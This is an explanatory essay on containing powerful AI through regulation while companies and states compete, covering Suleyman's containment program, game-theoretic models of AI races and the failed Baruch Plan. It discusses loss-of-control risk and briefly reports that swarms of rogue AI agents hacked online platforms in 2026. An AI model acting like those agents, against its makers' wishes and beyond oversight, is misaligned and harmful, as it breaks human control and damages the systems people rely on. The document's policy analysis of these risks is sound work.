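# Can Powerful AI Be Contained by Coordinated Regulation While Companies and States Compete?

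## What does it mean to contain AI, and why is it proposed?

Containing artificial intelligence (AI) means keeping its development, spread and use within limits that society sets and can enforce. The term was popularized by Mustafa Suleyman, a British entrepreneur who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010 and now runs Microsoft's AI division. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), Suleyman and his co-author Bhaskar define containment as the ability to "monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies". They mainly have in mind AI and synthetic biology, the design of new organisms and the redesign of existing ones.

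The term "containment" comes from the Cold War, when the American diplomat George Kennan urged the West to use military, economic and cultural pressure to hold the Soviet Union within its borders. In *Containment for AI*, Suleyman (2024) proposes a similarly broad program, but one aimed at a balance between people and their tools rather than at an enemy. He wants interlocking technical, legal, cultural and political controls that leave a society able to refuse AI as a last resort. He would completely seal off only a few things, such as rogue malware.

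Containment differs from alignment, the attempt to make an AI system care enough about people not to harm them. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) asks for both, but uses "contain" more narrowly to mean securing a system smarter than its makers. Regulation mostly concerns the wider sense of containment. A model that faithfully does what its user wants can still be dangerous if the user is a terrorist.

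### How companies make frontier models

Building a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models at a given time, takes chips, data, algorithms and people. The core of the model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. During training, the network receives text and predicts what comes next, and a program then adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next prediction. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the network can reproduce grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning. A second stage rewards it for useful answers and finished tasks, such as repairing software. This stage turns the text predictor into an assistant or an agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps by itself.

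Few people can design this process, and they are expensive to hire, but the chips cost far more. Developers run many thousands of chips together for weeks or months. The usual measure of this effort is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Suleyman said that training compute for large models grew by a factor of a billion over the decade to 2024. The chips depend on a narrow supply chain. According to Gervet's notes on the book, Nvidia designs the leading chips, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and ASML in the Netherlands supplies the equipment.

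Training an AI model produces a file containing its weights, which takes a large data center to make but only a storage drive to copy. A developer that keeps the weights on its own computers and sells access can monitor its customers and cut them off. A developer that releases an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, permanently gives up that control.

As of December 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, offer the strongest models to the public. Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI (now part of SpaceX) also build large models. Microsoft's superintelligence team under Suleyman put the company in more direct competition with its collaborator OpenAI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief*. The main Chinese developers include Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Chinese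 companies make the best open-weight models, which are some months behind the leading American models.

### The dangers

Much of the alarm concerns misuse. A capable model can help an attacker break into computer systems, and it might guide someone without specialist training through making a biological weapon. Suleyman and Bhaskar describe a seminar at which a professor pointed out that a benchtop DNA synthesizer costs a few tens of thousands of dollars, and concluded that one person now probably "has the capacity to kill a billion people". Loss of control is a separate danger, in which AI systems act against their makers' wishes and the makers cannot stop them. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, reported that swarms of rogue agents had hacked online platforms, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. States might also fight over AI, or because of it. Kissinger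 and Allison, in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, asked whether AI could erode the nuclear deterrents on which the present order rests.

Suleyman's emphasis has shifted from misuse towards the risks of artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. In 2023 he told Rob Wiblin of the podcast 80,000 Hours, in *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, that the obsession with superintelligence had distracted policymakers from misuse, and that AI pursuing its own agenda would become a legitimate concern in perhaps eight to twelve years. By November 2025 he was writing that nobody he had met had a reassuring answer to how to make superintelligence safe. A year later he told the news site Axios that "if we can't align it we should not build it", according to The News International's *Microsoft executives draw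 a red line* (2026).

The book concedes that each catastrophe may be unlikely but argues that the harm would be large enough to justify containment. Scott Shapiro, a professor of law and philosophy at Yale, objected in a 2023 Guardian review, which Picciano reprints, that this is weak support for such costly proposals when climate change is already happening. The agent incidents of 2026 weaken his objection with respect to loss of control, but they provide little evidence about how likely an engineered pandemic is.

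### Why Suleyman expects AI to spread

Suleyman argues from history that nearly every foundational technology becomes cheaper and easier to use, then spreads everywhere. Europe had one printing press in the 1440s and about a thousand presses fifty years later. He allows nuclear weapons only as a "very partial and uneasy exception". The tendency should be strongest for general-purpose technologies, those with uses across the whole economy, because their many buyers fund improvements that lower the price, which attracts more buyers.

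In *AI's Wave* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024), Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs say that professional historians would find the picture of successive waves simplistic. A list of foundational technologies also includes only the ones that spread, so we can't tell from it how often societies held a technology back.

In addition to the historical argument, Suleyman names four features that make AI and synthetic biology unusually hard to contain. Their effects are asymmetric, so a small group can do harm that once required a state. They improve very fast. They are "omni-use", or usable for many purposes, so a rule aimed at a dangerous application easily catches harmless ones too. And they increasingly operate without a person directing each step.

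Several incentives also drive AI development. Governments want an advantage over their rivals and fear being at a disadvantage. Companies want profit. Scientists work in a culture of open publication, so a method discovered in one laboratory soon reaches the others. Ego also drives founders and researchers, who want to be first. Readingraphics' *Book Summary* lists global challenges as a fifth force, because societies need new tools against problems such as climate change and disease. These pressures are largely independent, so a laboratory with no interest in profit still has ambitious researchers and a government that worries about its rivals.

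Suleyman's own work illustrates his argument. When Wiblin interviewed him, he was running Inflection AI, a start-up that planned training runs 10 to 100 times larger than the one behind GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Asked whether this sped up the race he was warning about, he said that such models would be no less likely if he stayed out. He added that training at that scale was not dangerous, and that he would step back from specific capabilities when necessary.

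### The dilemma

If AI spreads without limits, more people will gain the means to cause a catastrophe. A government trying to make such a catastrophe impossible would have to watch everyone who might build or misuse the technology, and Suleyman and Bhaskar fear this would create a surveillance state with no natural limit. They look for a "narrow path" that balances openness and control to avoid both catastrophe and dystopia, and they expect the chances of staying on it to shrink as the technology gets cheaper.

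Diplomatic Courier's *Keeping AIs in Their Box* summarizes Suleyman's three options: halt progress, let it continue unchecked, or contain it. He rejects a halt because states and companies will not unilaterally give up something so valuable, and because technologically stagnant societies lose the capacity to solve their problems and so tend to collapse.

The risk of stagnation is a reason against halting technology in general, but a weaker reason against a moratorium on one kind of AI. A society that stopped the largest training runs would keep all its other technology and the AI models it already had. The main objection to such a moratorium is that rivals will not agree to it, but that depends on politics, which could change.

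### The ten steps

The book's plan for staying on the path has ten steps, which start with engineers and expand to include the public. Heuer (2024) prints a similar list in *AI and society*, alongside an interview with Suleyman.

1. Technical safety: fund research on controlling AI on the scale of the Apollo program.
2. Audits: let outsiders test models and check that the safeguards work.
3. Choke points: use bottlenecks such as the chip supply chain to slow development and buy time.
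4. Makers: bring critics into the companies, so that controls are part of the design.
5. Businesses: create companies that answer to a social purpose as well as to profit.
6. Government: build technical expertise inside the state, license advanced systems and cushion the harm.
7. Alliances: negotiate treaties against the spread of the most dangerous capabilities.
8. Culture: share failures openly, as aviation does after a crash.
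9. Movements: organize public pressure for controls.
10. Coherence: make the other nine reinforce one another, and aim at a new stable balance instead of relying on delay.

Treaties by definition require governments to coordinate, and so in practice does controlling choke points in the supply chain, because the chain crosses several countries and one that kept selling could undo the others' restrictions. A single country can begin licensing and auditing, but its rules don't cover developers abroad. Safety research, critics inside companies, new kinds of company, open reporting of failures and public movements can all start without agreement between states, although competition may weaken them.

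### Necessary, but possible?

The first chapter of *The Coming Wave* is titled "Containment Is Not Possible" and the thirteenth "Containment Must Be Possible", a tension that reviewers noticed. Brad Worley, a US Air Force captain, complains in Air University's review that Suleyman proposes measures he admits are unrealistic. Issues in Science and Technology questions the Apollo comparison because landing on the moon was a daunting problem, while an international safety program would be a "wicked" one, more like ending poverty than flying a rocket. Shapiro found no explanation of how anyone would enforce the treaty, or of why companies would put 20% of their research budgets into safety when they could be rushing products to market. Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025), reviewing the book for the military journal Joint Force Quarterly, accept the diagnosis but think Suleyman relies on the nation-state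 for a task that requires states to give up some sovereignty.

These objections are partly right. Showing that something is necessary does not show that it is achievable, and the word "must" obscures the difference. Suleyman does not really dispute this; he told Heuer that containment looks almost impossible in many respects. But he argues that partial containment is still worthwhile. He writes in the book that societies can slow some of these technologies for a while, and he calls containment a critical first step, not a final answer to technology's problems. For example, he told Wiblin that he wanted the large providers to forbid the use of their models in election campaigns. He knew that campaigners could turn to open-weight models instead, but he thought the rule would still make the practice a little harder and a little more taboo.

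How much partial limits help depends on the danger. Fraud, election spam and routine hacking do damage roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so a rule that stops half the attempts prevents about half the harm. But someone trying to engineer a pandemic needs to succeed only once. Partial limits lower the odds of that in any given year and leave time to prepare vaccines and detection, but the remaining risk accumulates over time.

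### What rules can limit, and how strictly

A review on the forum LessWrong, also titled *The Coming Wave*, criticizes Suleyman for explaining at length why containment in general is hard but saying little about whether some rules are easier to enforce than others. The criticism is good because "containing AI" can refer to limits at quite different stages of a model's development and use.

| What the rule limits | Example | What affects its chances |
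|---|---|---|
| Research | No work on recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build more capable successors) | Ideas travel easily, and a small team leaves little for an inspector to find |
| Training | A cap on the size of training runs | Large runs need scarce chips and a great deal of power, but better methods shrink the need |
| Release | Safety tests before launch; no publication of weights | The developer controls the decision, but nobody can recall published weights |
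| Access | Identity checks on customers; screening of orders for synthetic DNA | It works only if nearly every supplier takes part |
| Use | No help with weapons; no electioneering | The law reaches known companies more easily than anonymous users or foreign states |

Each of these limits can be mild or severe. Licensing allows development if the developer obtains permission and meets conditions. Pacing deliberately slows the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. A moratorium is an agreed stop to a defined kind of AI development until stated conditions are met. Deccan Herald's *AI where's the control key* reports that thousands of AI scientists called for a six-month moratorium after the release of GPT-4. A permanent ban has no exit conditions. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2023) argues for a relatively strict limit, under which developers would not build artificial general intelligence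 (AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can) and would develop other kinds of AI instead.

A compute threshold, the amount of training compute above which a rule applies, can be used with any of these approaches. A legislature can require a license for models above the threshold or ban them. Thresholds are attractive because a developer can estimate compute before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But better algorithms achieve the same ability with less compute, so models below a fixed threshold become more capable each year.

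Public debate often blurs these degrees. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a plan to slow AI development in September 2026, Herrera noted that it was unclear whether a pause among companies would mean a moratorium on certain work or merely a slowdown, and how anyone would monitor it. Enforcing a ban on training above a threshold requires inspectors to find large training runs, while enforcing a slower pace requires them to know how capable each company's unreleased models are. Suleyman asked for roughly this information that month when he called on laboratories to disclose their models' capabilities to responsible third parties. A ban is probably easier to check than a slowdown but harder to get anyone to sign, because it asks the parties to give up more. Licensing is easier still to enact, since one government can do it alone, but it binds only the developers within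 that government's reach, and the rest can carry on. Suleyman sees the same difficulty for any developer that holds back, because less safe systems may develop faster and operate more freely unless companies and governments coordinate.

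## Why would rivals keep racing if all of them would be safer stopping?

The usual answer comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. A game-theoretic model lists the players, their possible moves and each player's payoff from every combination of moves. Strategists applied such models to nuclear deterrence during the Cold War, and a small literature has applied them to AI since 2013. Most of the disagreement in that literature is about which of two simple games the race resembles.

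### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the American research organization RAND, devised the game in 1950. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents a version for two countries deciding whether to race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). Country A's payoff comes first in each cell.

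| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each choose whether to race or hold back. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and nothing by holding back. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B, so they both race and get 2 each when they could have had 3. Mutual racing is the only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side can gain by changing only its own. A promise to stop doesn't help, because each side would gain by breaking it.

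In a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if the other does too, but races if it expects the other to race.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B races, A still does better by racing, since 1 is better than 0. But if B holds back, A now gets more by holding back too, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria. Only the order of the numbers matters, and the two games differ only in whether racing alone beats holding back together. An agreement to escape a prisoner's dilemma therefore needs penalties heavy enough to change the payoffs. In a trust dilemma, an agreement only has to convince each side that the other is complying.

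### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented the first formal model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity toward rivals, so at an enmity of 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

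Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its precautions slightly becomes slightly more likely to win, and winning matters more to it the greater its enmity toward its rivals. But the cut also adds risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one case in n when there are n equal teams. Teams keep cutting until the added risk offsets the gain. This happens at a safety level of s = μ/(enmity × n), or at complete safety if that figure exceeds 1, where μ measures how much skill counts relative to corner-cutting. The chance of disaster therefore rises with the number of teams and with enmity, and falls as μ grows.

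Armstrong and his co-authors also solve the game for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ at 1.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

Knowledge of capabilities usually makes the race more dangerous because teams can tell when a gamble is worth taking. A leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions until the rival has no reason to cut further, whereas a leader that sees nobody near can be careful. But when enmity is low, full knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, as in the last row. And when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, extra teams reduce the danger, because only weak teams gamble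 and the winner among many teams is seldom weak.

This result suggests that openness will not always calm a race. An inspector can help solve a trust dilemma by confirming that a rival has stopped. But if the inspector also reveals that the rival is only weeks behind, the race could become more reckless if the agreement breaks down.

The model is limited here because its teams can't stop racing and can only choose how carefully to build. Also, a disaster in the model can never be worse than losing to the most hated rival, which is hard to accept if the disaster is human extinction.

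### When a pause serves a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) removes both limits. Two of the paper's seven authors, including Anthony Aguirre, belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, but readers can check the mathematics. In the paper's model, two states each choose once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause to make it safe. A safe win is worth 1, and every other gain or loss is measured relative to that.

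- **Δ**, the capability gap, is the leader's head start. At parity it is 0.
- **W**, the winner's advantage, runs from 0 to 1. A state that loses a safe race gets 1 − W, so at W = 1 the winner takes everything.
- **C** is the cost of losing control of ASI, which falls on both states. At C = 3, losing control is three times as bad as a safe win is good.
- **σ** stands for technological uncertainty. The larger it is, the less a head start guarantees victory.
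- **s** is the safety level of a state that races. The authors set it at 0.85, which means a 15% chance of catastrophe if that state wins. A state that pauses has a safety level of 1 and runs no risk.

If both states race or both pause, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A state that races while its rival pauses gets a boost of B = (1 − s)/σ. With s = 0.85 and σ = 0.1, B is 1.5, so racing while an equal rival pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

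Each state has two thresholds. Let P be its own chance of winning when both make the same choice. It will pause if its rival pauses when

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1

and it will pause even if its rival races when

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1.

Both thresholds rise with W, because a bigger prize justifies more risk. They also rise with 1 − P, the state's chance of losing, because a state that is more likely to lose has more to gain from cutting corners.

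Take two equal states, W = 1 and σ = 0.1. The thresholds are then about 1.59 and 8.86. The expected payoffs on either side of them look like this:

| C | Both pause | Race while the rival pauses | Pause while the rival races | Both race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.31 | −0.18 | Trust dilemma |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Both pause |

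At C = 10, a state pauses even if its rival races. The pausing state still has an 18% chance of developing powerful AI first, and if it does, there is no catastrophe.

In a trust dilemma with these same payoffs, a state should pause at C = 2 only if it is at least 79% confident that its rival will pause too. At C = 4, 31% confidence is enough. So a government that greatly fears losing control can pause despite considerable doubt about its rival, while one that is only moderately worried needs much more assurance.

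A capability gap makes the leader more willing to pause than the follower. At Δ = 0.2, the leader wins 88% of the time if both make the same choice. It has so little to gain from racing that it pauses whenever the follower does, and once C passes 1.35 it pauses even if the follower races. The follower has only a 12% chance if both make the same choice, but racing against a paused leader would raise that to 38%, so it won't pause until C reaches 3.56. When C is between 1.35 and 3.56, the leader pauses and the follower races.

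Roussel and colleagues name four "worlds" according to which choices are stable. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, they occur at these values of C:

| World | What happens | At parity | At Δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.59 | Below 1.35 |
| Trust | Each pauses if it expects the other to | 1.59 to 8.86 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races | Does not occur | 1.35 to 3.56 |
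| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.86 | Above 3.56 |

A clear lead therefore makes a mutual pause harder to reach, because the follower has to fear ASI more than an equal would before agreeing to it. But once the follower is frightened enough, the pause is secure, since the leader would have paused anyway. Equals can agree at a much lower level of fear, but mistrust alone can then break their agreement. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, predicts that China will reject any deal to slow AI that leaves it permanently in second place, which is how a follower in the Subversion world behaves.

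Lowering the stakes makes restraint easier everywhere. If W drops from 1 to 0.7, so that the loser of a safe race still gets 0.3, the thresholds at parity fall to about 0.81 and 5.91. At Δ = 0.2, the range in which only the leader pauses falls to 0.65–2.19. More uncertainty also helps. Doubling σ to 0.2 halves the boost from racing, and with W back at 1, the thresholds at parity fall to about 0.76 and 2.16.

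### How far to trust these numbers

The 15% risk is a guess, which Roussel and colleagues support with a survey in which between 38% and 51% of some 2,700 AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction or permanent loss of control. But those researchers were judging the risk from advanced AI in general, while the model's figure should cover only the extra risk from racing. The model also assumes that a pause is perfectly safe, which makes pausing look better than it is.

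The range of C that produces a trust dilemma at parity depends heavily on the guessed risk. It runs from 2.93 to 5.16 at a 5% risk and from 0.58 to 21.3 at a 30% risk. The range widens at both ends because s affects both danger and speed in the formulas, so a state that accepts more danger also gains more speed. In reality, some precautions barely delay a developer and others delay it a great deal, so danger and speed are much less closely linked.

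"Pause" also has an unusual meaning here. When both states pause, one of them still goes on to win ASI safely, and each equal state's payoff of 0.50 is its half share in that prize. This describes careful development better than a moratorium that might last for decades. A government that expected a moratorium to leave everyone without ASI would compare racing with the world as it is. A 2026 LessWrong essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, makes that comparison, assuming that nothing changes if nobody builds and that a side building alone either wins or dooms everyone. If doom is k times as bad as winning is good, building alone stops being attractive once the chance of doom passes 1/(1 + k). The threshold is 50% when k is 1, 10% when k is 9 and 1% when k is 99.

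Modelling the race with two players is defensible while chips and talent remain so concentrated in two countries, but it makes restraint look easier than it would be among many. Dasdan (2026) argues in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that AI development is a dilemma with many players in which racing is always the better choice for each, if the payoffs meet certain conditions. On his own rough index of such problems, transformative AI scores worse than climate change, nuclear weapons or bank runs. He draws partly on an older finding that the temptation to defect grows with the number of players when each bears only a small share of the damage. That finding fits companies better than countries facing extinction, because each country would lose everything no matter how many others did too. But if ten companies or countries are racing, one that stops does little to reduce the danger.

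States also revisit their decisions. A pause might be sensible for two years, then stop being so once further safety work brings little and the fear of being overtaken has grown. Different players within a state can also have different interests. Roussel and colleagues note that an American president plays a separate game every four years, in which short-term results count for more than the national interest over decades.

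### What changes if the race has many rounds

A RAND model handles time better. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects precautions. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss c. A careful country facing an accelerating one reaches AGI first with probability x, which is below one half. G is the difference between the payoffs of arriving first and second. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x) × G is greater than c, and a trust dilemma, a type of coordination game, when it is smaller. For example, if G is 8 and x is 0.3, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, unless c exceeds 1.6.

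Despite its title, the RAND report allows for either game, as do Roussel and colleagues. They disagree about whether restraint by one side alone can help. RAND assumes that the damage occurs as soon as anyone accelerates, so a careful country gains nothing by holding back against a racing rival, however great the harm. Roussel and colleagues assume that the danger comes only from the winner, so a careful country can prevent the catastrophe by winning. Their assumption fits loss of control over the first ASI, while RAND's fits dangers that build up during the race, such as the spread of weapons knowledge or a crisis between nuclear powers.

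The researchers then let the race run for an unknown number of rounds. In each round AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and the countries collect interim returns from the AI they already have. The countries will now keep taking care if doing so brings higher interim returns than accelerating alone, by a margin that depends on how soon AGI is likely to come. When p is 0.9, an interim advantage of 0.11 per round is enough to cancel a net temptation of 1 to race for AGI.

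That is encouraging only if careful development earns more than racing before AGI arrives, and the model does not determine whether it does. If faster developers win the customers, racing earns more in the interim, and a long wait for AGI makes cooperation harder to sustain.

Repetition also lets each country threaten to accelerate for good if the other cheats once. If AGI is far enough off, the threat works as long as mutual care yields more in the meantime than mutual racing. It also requires that countries can detect cheating and respond before the cheater reaches AGI. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) extends a related RAND model to risks that accumulate over time and finds that these risks could also create conditions for cooperation.

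### The argument that racing defeats itself

All these models take the payoffs as given, but *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) questions them. Those who want the United States to race assume that ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. The paper accepts these premises and argues that they make racing extremely dangerous for the country that does it.

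One argument against racing is that it could start a war. If artificial superintelligence (ASI) could disable a rival's nuclear deterrent, China or Russia would see an American ASI project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centers before the project was finished. The United States could avoid this if its rivals did not grasp the importance of ASI, but the case for racing assumes that they do. It could try to keep the project secret, but the project would probably be too large to hide. Its rivals might also hold off because they expected to win, but then the race would be close and the United States might lose it.

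Katzke and Futerman add two dangers that would remain even without a war. A system able to overpower the armies of great powers would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge of it would hold more power at home than a democracy could check. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, which states can escape by verifying each other's restraint.

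The argument is persuasive to anyone who holds those premises, but less so to a government that wants supremacy for its own sake and will risk its survival to get it. Katzke and Futerman also expect verification to be feasible because an ASI project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That may be optimistic, since companies now develop the most capable models as commercial products.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the prisoner's dilemma that opened this discussion and change its payoffs step by step until it becomes the trust dilemma. They lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 because racing is dangerous. Some of the dangers, such as a preventive war or the gradual transfer of power to machines, would remain even if every AI did what its owner wanted. Racing also makes safety research less effective. A test that shows a model to be dangerous is of little use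 to a developer that can't risk stopping, and if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models.

Next they lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. Finally they raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, to reflect what countries could achieve together.

After the first two changes, racing alone and mutual restraint are both worth 3, and racing is still better against a racing rival, so a country would lose nothing by racing and might gain. Restraint becomes clearly preferable only at the last step, when the paper adds the benefits of cooperation, some of which depend on an agreement that does not yet exist. The paper's case is therefore best read as a reason to seek such an agreement. It does not claim that a country should hold back against a rival that is certain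 to race. It replies that no rival is certain to race, and that a country which starts racing gives its rival a reason to follow. The paper's view in 2025 was that a true race to AGI had not begun, and it warned that calling such a race inevitable could bring it about.

*DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by imagining a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish might as well run, but two runners at the starting line should agree to cancel the race. Likewise, the closer two countries are in AI, the more each should want a truce. This is compatible with Roussel and colleagues' finding that the temptation to race is strongest near parity, because Goldstein and Salib compare racing with a joint cancellation, while Roussel and colleagues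 also ask what each side does when it can't count on the other to stop. Rivals that are nearly equal have the most to gain from a truce, but they also have the most to fear if the other side breaks it.

The law professors Craig Martin and Michael Kelly brought the argument to a wider policy audience in November 2026. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, hold that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Each state controls only its own development, so restraint is rational only if it expects the other to hold back too. In the companion article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly argue that outsiders can verify and audit limits on frontier development. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, states the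 condition more exactly: each side must be confident enough that the other is also constrained. She thinks this is possible without trust, through agreed warning signs and enforceable brakes.

### The case for racing

Many who favour racing accept that AI is dangerous, but they think an agreement would fail and leave the more careful side at the mercy of the other. The best-known version of this argument comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In a 2024 passage that *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reproduces, he argues that any government alarmed enough to want a treaty will also have understood that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". If AI systems begin to improve themselves rapidly, a country that breaks the treaty could gain a decisive lead before the others can react. Each side knows this about the other, so the agreement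 is unstable in a tight race. He adds that climate treaties have not gone well, though they ought to be much easier.

In a 2026 post reproduced in the same essay, Hunter Ash explains why nuclear deterrence is a poor guide to AGI. A country can build nuclear weapons without launching them, and the threat of retaliation keeps its rivals from launching theirs. But to those who fear AGI, "Making it and 'firing' it are the same action." A country that has kept its promise to stop has nothing to retaliate with when its rival's system comes online. Ash concludes that stopping makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50%.

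That figure is too high. It holds only if doom is no worse than victory is good, and most people would consider the loss of all human control much worse than that. But the rest of Ash's point still holds. The threat of future punishment sustains cooperation in repeated games, but it can't do so if one successful act of cheating ends the game. The parties to an agreement on ASI would have to detect cheating while they could still respond.

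Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out and answer three further arguments that supporters make for racing. The first is that aligned AGI could cure diseases and make societies much richer, so people would suffer from a delay. The second is that safety researchers may need advanced systems to study and to help them, so slowing AI would also slow safety work. The third is that a democracy that wins may use its power better than a dictatorship would. The second argument has some merit, but it supports building capable models and then taking time to work with them, which a race doesn't allow. The third is harder to dismiss. A government that accepts it will believe that losing to some rivals is far worse than losing to others, and so will set W close to 1.

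### The beliefs that decide the game

Much therefore depends on whether a short lead in AI turns into lasting dominance. Aschenbrenner thinks it does, because AI that improves AI would make a lead of months impossible to close. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt this for several reasons. Past general-purpose technologies took a long time to yield military superiority, which also depends on producing weapons in large numbers. Rivals can narrow a gap by distillation, which means training their own models on the leader's outputs, or by stealing the weights. In 2025, experts generally placed AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only the top level would stop a determined state. A country that might lose its lead to theft within weeks has less reason to take great risks for it.

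Governments also need to estimate how much danger racing adds, as distinct from how dangerous AI is overall. Slowing down brings little safety if careful and careless development are about equally likely to end in disaster, but a great deal if a year of extra work would remove most of the risk. Nobody has measured the added danger, so Roussel and colleagues had to guess it.

These beliefs depend on each other. Katzke and Futerman observe that ASI would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew very suddenly, since rivals could keep up with gradual growth. But in theory, sudden growth also carries the highest risk of losing control. Someone can consistently expect slow progress and modest risk, but then there is no great prize to race for. Expecting an explosive take-off with both an enormous prize and an enormous risk is also consistent, but then the race is probably a trust dilemma.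 Racing therefore makes sense only to someone who expects an explosive take-off without the danger, or who is firmly convinced that the rival will race regardless.

Governments act on what they believe about the risks, whether or not it is true. Roussel and colleagues think that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, and they cite open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several governments founded in 2023 and 2024. But much of this evidence concerns researchers and the public rather than governments, and the American government's AI plan of July 2025 had "Winning the Race" in its title. The models mostly assume that both sides hold the same beliefs, and persuading only one of them achieves little. Suppose that two equal states face the payoffs above for W = 1, and that one puts the cost of losing control at 4 while the other puts it at 1. The less worried state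 races whatever its rival does. The more worried state would gladly join a pause, but it expects its rival to race, so it races too.

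## Have states contained other dangerous technologies?

Governments have tried to hold back dangerous technologies many times, with results ranging from near-complete success to cheating on a huge scale. Suleyman argues that such technologies spread almost inevitably, with nuclear weapons as a partial exception. Testing that claim means asking, for each technology, what states agreed to limit, who stood to gain by cheating, how others could check compliance, and what happened.

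### The plan to put the atom under international control

The boldest attempt, and one of the earliest, was the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, a plan that consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer drew up for the US State Department in March 1946. They assumed that inspectors alone could not keep countries from building nuclear bombs, so they proposed a new United Nations authority that would own the world's uranium and other bomb materials and have a monopoly on every activity with a military use. The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that no country would gain a large advantage if the arrangement collapsed.

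President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress liked, to present the American proposal at the UN. Baruch toughened it, and his version of June 1946 removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters and threatened violators with "immediate, swift, and sure punishment". A survey of Soviet resources would come first, and the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. A few days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. All countries would destroy their bombs within three months, and each would punish its own violators. In December, ten countries voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

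Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure of the Baruch Plan "overdetermined", meaning that there were more than enough causes to produce it. One cause was the order of the steps. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Baruch wanted it to give up both before the United States committed itself. Another cause was the difficulty of verification, because inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown it which Soviet sites to bomb. Stalin had in any case committed himself to building a bomb. Both countries continued their weapons programmes during the talks, so each had something to gain from delay.

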